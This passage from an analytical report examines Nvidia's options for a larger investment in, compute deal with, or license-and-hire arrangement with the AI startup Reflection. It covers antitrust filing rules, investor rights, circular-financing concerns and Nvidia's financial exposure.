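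The government would find it harder to show harm. Groq competed in chips, Nvidia's main business, which Nvidia already dominated. Reflection competes with Nvidia's Nemotron models, which are free, and both face many other open models. A license-and-hire deal that ended Reflection's independence would affect competition about as much as an outright purchase, and the case for blocking a purchase also looks weak. The government's case could be stronger if Reflection's next model were much better than its competitors, or if Nvidia used its chip supply to pressure the startup into a deal.

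On the public evidence, a Poolside-style deal with Reflection would very likely draw a US inquiry. If the government sued the companies for not filing a merger notification, it would probably lose unless it found a hidden restriction or revealing documents. A Section 7 case would be weaker than one over the Groq deal.

Nvidia could reduce the uncertainty by asking the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. Nvidia could also agree to an exclusive license and file a notification. Either step would give up much of the speed that makes the structure attractive, and an exclusive license would bar Reflection from using its own technology unless Nvidia licensed it back.

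## Raising the stake or supplying more computing power

Bloomberg's source described only a larger investment or an offer of computing power. Riley, citing the FT, reports that Nvidia might combine the two. Nvidia could provide much of this help without notifying antitrust authorities.

### Shares, chips and guarantees

Nvidia's simplest option would be to buy new shares. At Reflection's last post-money valuation of $27.5 billion, $1 billion would buy 3.5% of the company and raise Nvidia's estimated stake from 9–12% to about 12–15%. Reaching 25% would cost $5 billion to $6 billion.

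Nvidia could supply computing power through cloud companies it already supports. Its July filing includes $36 billion of rental commitments under which these companies buy its systems and may rent the capacity to others at a better price. Nvidia could steer Reflection toward this capacity, or rent it and let Reflection use it.

Nvidia has also signed $20 billion of data-center leases that it expects to pass on to other companies. The leases start between early 2027 and early 2029, so they could help with Reflection's later models but not the one now in training.

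Nvidia could also extend credit to Reflection. It gives some customers up to a year to pay, but only those with investment-grade credit ratings, which Reflection almost certainly lacks. A lease would suit a startup better. Neowin's *OpenAI leases Nvidia chips as a part of its $100 billion agreement* describes a plan for OpenAI to spread the cost of its chips over their useful life.

Finally, Nvidia could guarantee Reflection's rent so that a landlord would build a data center for a tenant with little revenue. Nvidia did this for OpenAI in Ohio, where SB Energy will own the site. If OpenAI defaults, SB Energy must first try to find another tenant at the same rent and then try to sell the site, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings*. Nvidia pays only the remaining shortfall and can take over the lease instead. OpenAI has promised to repay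 Nvidia, but it may be unable to after defaulting on its rent.

Along with that deal, Nvidia (2026) announced a $1.5 billion investment in SB Energy, so it can support a customer by investing in the customer's landlord. A smaller guarantee might suit Reflection's planned data center in South Korea, although nobody has reported one.

### What rights the shares would carry

The rights attached to an investment can matter more than its size. These are the ones large startup investors most often negotiate:

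| Right | What it allows | Does Nvidia have it at Reflection? |
|---|---|---|
| Board seat | Voting on budgets, hiring of executives and a sale | Apparently not, since the known directors include nobody from Nvidia |
| Observer seat | Attending board meetings without a vote | Unknown |
| Information rights | Receiving regular accounts and forecasts | Unknown, but likely |
| Pro rata right | Buying enough new shares to keep the same percentage | Unknown, but likely |
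| First refusal on a sale | Matching another buyer's offer for the company | Unknown |
| Veto | Blocking certain decisions, such as a sale | Unknown |

Startups routinely give their largest investors information and pro rata rights, so Nvidia probably has both. A right of first refusal over the whole company is rarer, and it would make anyone else less likely to buy Reflection outright. AMD, for example, might spend months preparing an offer only for Nvidia to match it. Fewer bidders would mean a lower price, so Reflection's other shareholders should want a lot of money for such a right.

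A supply contract can also give Nvidia influence. It might let Nvidia stop deliveries if a competitor bought Reflection, or offer the best price only to a customer that used no other company's chips. Reflection's investors and customers would need to read that contract as well as the share agreement.

### Nvidia's partnership with Thinking Machines Lab

The best model for a combined deal is Nvidia's March 10, 2026 agreement with Thinking Machines Lab. Nvidia announced a "significant investment" in the startup and a plan to deploy at least one gigawatt of its Vera Rubin systems, starting in early 2027. The companies would also jointly design training and serving systems for Nvidia's chips. Bloomberg's *Nvidia to Invest in Thinking Machines Lab and Supply AI Chips* (2026) notes that Nvidia had already invested in the startup in 2025, as it had in Reflection.

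In 2025 Jensen Huang estimated that a data center able to use one gigawatt of electricity cost about $50 billion, of which roughly $35 billion went to Nvidia GPUs. Thinking Machines, which had only about 120 employees in March according to Axios' *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal*, could not plausibly pay that itself. A cloud company would probably have to buy the systems and rent them to the startup. Neither Nvidia nor Thinking Machines has said who would buy them or how large Nvidia's stake in the startup is.

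They also haven't said whether the investment depends on the startup using the chips. By contrast, under its 2025 letter of intent with OpenAI, Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in stages, as OpenAI brought each gigawatt of Nvidia systems into use, according to Fortune (2025). That plan was never carried out in full. By February 2026 Nvidia was close to investing $30 billion instead, a person familiar with the matter said in Reuters' *Nvidia close to investing US$30 billion in OpenAI's mega funding round* (2026). A large investment announced for Reflection could also shrink if it depended on later steps.

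A full gigawatt would be far more power than Reflection has used so far, about 50 times what Beam's largest training run needed. That run used 10,500 GB300s, which needed about 20 megawatts at about 2 kilowatts per chip, including the rest of the server. A deal for 100 megawatts would give Reflection five times as much power as the run needed. A data center of that size would cost about $5 billion at Huang's 2025 prices, including $3.5 billion of Nvidia GPUs.

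### How much of $1 billion could return to Nvidia

If Nvidia gave Reflection cash, some of the money would come back through Reflection's landlords:

1. Nvidia pays Reflection $1 billion for new shares.
2. Reflection spends part of the money on rent to SpaceX and Nebius, and the rest on staff, data and other costs.
3. SpaceX and Nebius use part of the rent to pay for Nvidia systems. The rest covers buildings, electricity, interest and profit.
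4. Nvidia records its sales of those systems as revenue, about three-quarters of which is gross profit.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the money Reflection spends on computing (assumed) | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| Share of the rent that pays for Nvidia systems (assumed) | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Nvidia's revenue | $180 million | $400 million | $665 million |
| Nvidia's gross profit, at a 74.8% margin | $135 million | $299 million | $497 million |

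The high case uses 70%, Huang's ratio of GPU cost to construction cost. That figure is probably too high for rent, which also covers electricity and the landlord's profit.

In the middle case, Nvidia would pay $1 billion for shares and earn back $299 million, so its net cost would be $701 million. It would lose that amount if the shares became worthless. Nvidia therefore can't profit just by getting back part of the money it invests. It needs Reflection to succeed, or to bring in customers and investors who spend their own money.

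If Nvidia required Reflection to spend the whole sum directly on Nvidia systems, more of the money would return to Nvidia. Nvidia would receive $1 billion in revenue and make $748 million in gross profit, reducing its effective cost to $252 million.

The return could also be much lower than in the table. SpaceX already has the GB300s that Reflection rents, so Reflection's rent leads to new orders for Nvidia only if SpaceX later spends it on more chips. Reflection's payments to Nebius are more likely to produce a new sale soon, because that contract is for Nvidia's newest chips, according to The Next Web. If chips are scarce, Nvidia could have sold the same ones to another customer, so its investment would change who got them without increasing its sales.

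Nvidia would report the benefit before any loss. It records a private investment as an asset, not an expense, so the $1 billion would not reduce its profit, but the chip sales would increase it. It also revalues such shares when it observes a new price. If Nvidia paid 20% more per share than investors did in April, it would normally record a gain of about $500 million to $700 million on the shares it already owns.

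### Does circular financing inflate demand?

Critics argue that deals like these make demand for chips look stronger than it is. Hong (2026), in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*, asks whether the investment or the revenue came first. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Invests $2 Billion More in CoreWeave, Offers New Chip* (2026) counts Nvidia's January investment in CoreWeave, a cloud company that buys Nvidia's chips, among the circular deals that have raised AI valuations and fears of a bubble.

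The other criticism is that circular financing spreads losses. If a startup fails, its investors, cloud providers and their lenders can all lose money at once. Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026) describes a fear of "systemic financial risks". In November the Bank of England warned that AI financing had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", making stress in one area more likely to spread, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). Morgan Stanley analysts had written in August that investors were finding it harder to judge how much companies might owe, according to Semafor's *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion backstop for OpenAI data center* (2026).

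Nvidia rejected the criticism in a memo to analysts in November 2025. It said that it did not rely on financing its customers to increase its revenue, that its investments were small compared with its sales, and that the companies it invested in got most of their money from others.

The second claim is now much weaker. Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on shares in other companies in the nine months to October 2026, nearly twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026). This spending equaled about 20% of its revenue in those months, up from about 3%.

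Nvidia's own investments still can't account for most of its sales. If 40% of the $58.1 billion returned as revenue, as in the middle case for Reflection, that would be about $23 billion, or 8% of Nvidia's sales in those nine months. In the high case, the share would be 13%. The largest cloud companies, which have big businesses outside AI, accounted for about 56% of Nvidia's data-center revenue last quarter, according to secwatch.observer.

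But these percentages leave out borrowing. Others are often willing to fund a startup that has $1 billion from Nvidia, partly because they trust Nvidia's judgment. The guarantees have a larger effect for the same reason. At Huang's ratio, the 4.25 gigawatts covered by the Ohio guarantee would power about $149 billion of Nvidia GPUs, and Nvidia pays nothing unless OpenAI defaults. The direct loop is fairly small, but Nvidia's support may influence a much larger part of its sales.

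Nvidia is reducing its own part in the financing. In August it lined up Blackstone, Apollo, Goldman Sachs and other firms to finance $500 billion of AI infrastructure, which The Information interpreted as a move away from being the lender of last resort. This answers the criticism that Nvidia is paying for its own sales, but does less to address the Bank of England's concern, because it moves the risk to other lenders.

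### What Nvidia could lose

Nvidia's filings show how much it has at stake if AI spending falls:

| Exposure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Shares mainly in private companies, July 2026 | $47.9 billion |
| Shares in public companies, July 2026 | $47.7 billion |
| Further investments it had promised, July 2026 | $25 billion |
| Maximum payments under guarantees, August 2026 | $108.5 billion |
| Commitments to suppliers, October 2026 | $390 billion |

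Nvidia's private holdings were worth only $3.8 billion in July 2025. They have also raised its reported profits. Gains on all its shareholdings came to $23.7 billion in the first half of the fiscal year, about 17% of pretax income.

An analyst told Osmonbekov that Nvidia was "double exposed", since a slowdown would reduce both its chip sales and the value of its shares in customers. Nvidia could probably survive this. If all the shares it held in July lost half their value, it would lose about $48 billion, less than its net income for the latest quarter. The Ohio guarantees don't start until the first buildings are finished, which Nvidia expects in its 2029 fiscal year. Its commitments to suppliers are a bigger danger, because it might have to pay for components for chips that customers no longer wanted.

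Reflection would hardly change any of this. In the middle case, $1 billion would add $400 million to Nvidia's sales, about a third of a percent of one quarter's revenue. Concerns about circular financing are therefore a weak reason to object to this investment, though they are a good reason to examine Nvidia's investments as a whole. They matter more to someone judging Reflection, because an investment by its main chip supplier is poor evidence that customers want Reflection's products. A round led by investors with nothing to sell to Reflection would be better evidence.

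### When a larger stake needs a premerger filing

The $133.9 million minimum for a premerger notification also applies to minority stakes, and the voting shares a buyer already owns count toward it. Nvidia's existing stake is probably worth well over $2 billion, so even a small purchase of voting shares could require a filing.

It's not publicly known whether Nvidia filed for review in 2025, and even if it did, it might have to file again to buy more shares. A company that has cleared one review can buy more shares for five years without filing again, but only up to the next threshold, which for Nvidia would probably be $1.339 billion. Its stake seems to have passed that value when Reflection's price rose in 2026. If Nvidia filed again and cleared the review, it could probably raise its stake to as much as 25% without another filing.

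The exemption for passive investors covers those who hold no more than 10% of the voting shares and buy "solely for the purpose of investment." A $1 billion purchase would probably take Nvidia above 10% and rule out the exemption. Even if Nvidia now has only 9.1%, it would reach the limit after spending about $280 million.

Nvidia would also have trouble presenting itself as passive. Under the FTC's rules, the investor must have no intention of "participating in the formulation, determination, or direction of the basic business decisions" of the company. When the FTC adopted the rule in 1978, it listed conduct that could be inconsistent with a passive purpose, including nominating a director and competing with the company. Nvidia competes with Reflection through its Nemotron models. The exemption would be even harder to justify if the deal had Nvidia's engineers help plan Reflection's next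 model.

The government enforces this limit. In 2016 the investment fund ValueAct agreed to pay $11 million for relying on the exemption while it tried to influence a merger between two oil-services companies whose shares it had bought.

Nvidia could avoid an immediate filing by buying non-voting shares or notes that convert into voting shares later. If the amounts were large enough, it would have to file before converting them. An ordinary chip order, cloud contract or rent guarantee doesn't normally need a filing, because Nvidia acquires no shares or business assets. If a deal combined computing power with a share purchase, Nvidia could therefore start supplying the computing power while the companies waited for approval of the purchase.

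### What influence short of control can do

*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, an FTC staff report published in January 2025, examined similar relationships between Microsoft and OpenAI, and between Anthropic and both Amazon and Google. The cloud companies received consultation rights, some control or exclusivity, and a share of revenue. The AI developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their partners' cloud services, so money returned to the investors there too.

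The staff identified three risks: other developers might find it harder to get computing power and engineers, the AI developers in the partnerships might find it harder to switch suppliers, and the cloud companies might see sensitive information that others couldn't. The staff did not conclude that any of the partnerships broke the law. Anthropic took money from both Amazon and Google, so a startup can accept such deals and still keep more than one supplier.

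Dependence on one supplier is the most serious of these risks for Reflection. It already uses Nvidia's chips, but a long contract could stop it from trying AMD's or Google's when its SpaceX contract ends. The risk to other labs is smaller than if Nvidia bought Reflection. With a 15% stake, Nvidia would gain only 15 cents for every dollar it added to Reflection's value, so it would have less reason to favor Reflection over its other customers.

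Later decisions show that authorities disagree about how much influence is enough for them to act. In March 2025 the UK's CMA found that Microsoft could materially influence OpenAI but did not control it. Because Microsoft had held that influence since 2019, the CMA found no new merger to review. The CMA can examine a stake of 15% or more for material influence, and sometimes a smaller one. A $1 billion investment could take Nvidia's stake to about the 15% level.

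Texas and other states sued BlackRock and two other fund managers over their minority stakes in competing coal companies. In May 2025 the Justice Department and the FTC told the court that investors lose the protection for passive shareholders if they use their shares to reduce competition. In August the judge let most of the case continue. Coal is a very different market, but the agencies' argument would also apply to Nvidia if it used its shares to stop Reflection from competing with Nemotron.

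### Public signs and a later purchase

A new funding round would be the clearest sign of this route, especially if Reflection also announced a number of chips or megawatts. A private sale of shares can also appear in a Form D, which US companies usually file with the Securities and Exchange Commission within 15 days. The form states the amount raised and names the directors but not the investors, and some startups use legal exemptions that don't require it. If the antitrust agencies ended a waiting period early, they would have to publish the decision.

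A larger stake or a computing deal would probably be hard to detect in Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reports its private holdings as a single total, and an extra $1 billion would be about 2% of it. A computing deal could also be hard to see if it went through an existing cloud partner. A new data-center lease, a larger contract with Nebius, or early access to Vera Rubin systems would be a useful clue to Nvidia's involvement, but Reflection could also arrange any of these without Nvidia's help.

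Nvidia could raise its stake now and still buy Reflection later, and it might prefer to wait until it had seen the model Reflection is now training. Waiting would save Nvidia from an expensive mistake if the model did poorly. But if the model succeeded and Reflection's price doubled to $50 billion, Nvidia would have to pay about $43 billion for the shares it didn't own, compared with about $22 billion at a price of $25 billion today.

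Nvidia's dealings with Poolside show how quickly a planned investment can turn into another kind of deal. In *Nvidia reportedly considers up to US$1 billion investment in AI startup Poolside*, Chang describes plans for Nvidia to invest $500 million to $1 billion in Poolside's funding round, with part of the new money going to GB300 chips. After that round failed, Nvidia agreed to its license-and-hire deal with Poolside. If Reflection ran short of money in 2027, Nvidia could make it a similar offer, and Reflection would find it harder to refuse a company that already supplied its chips and much of its capital.
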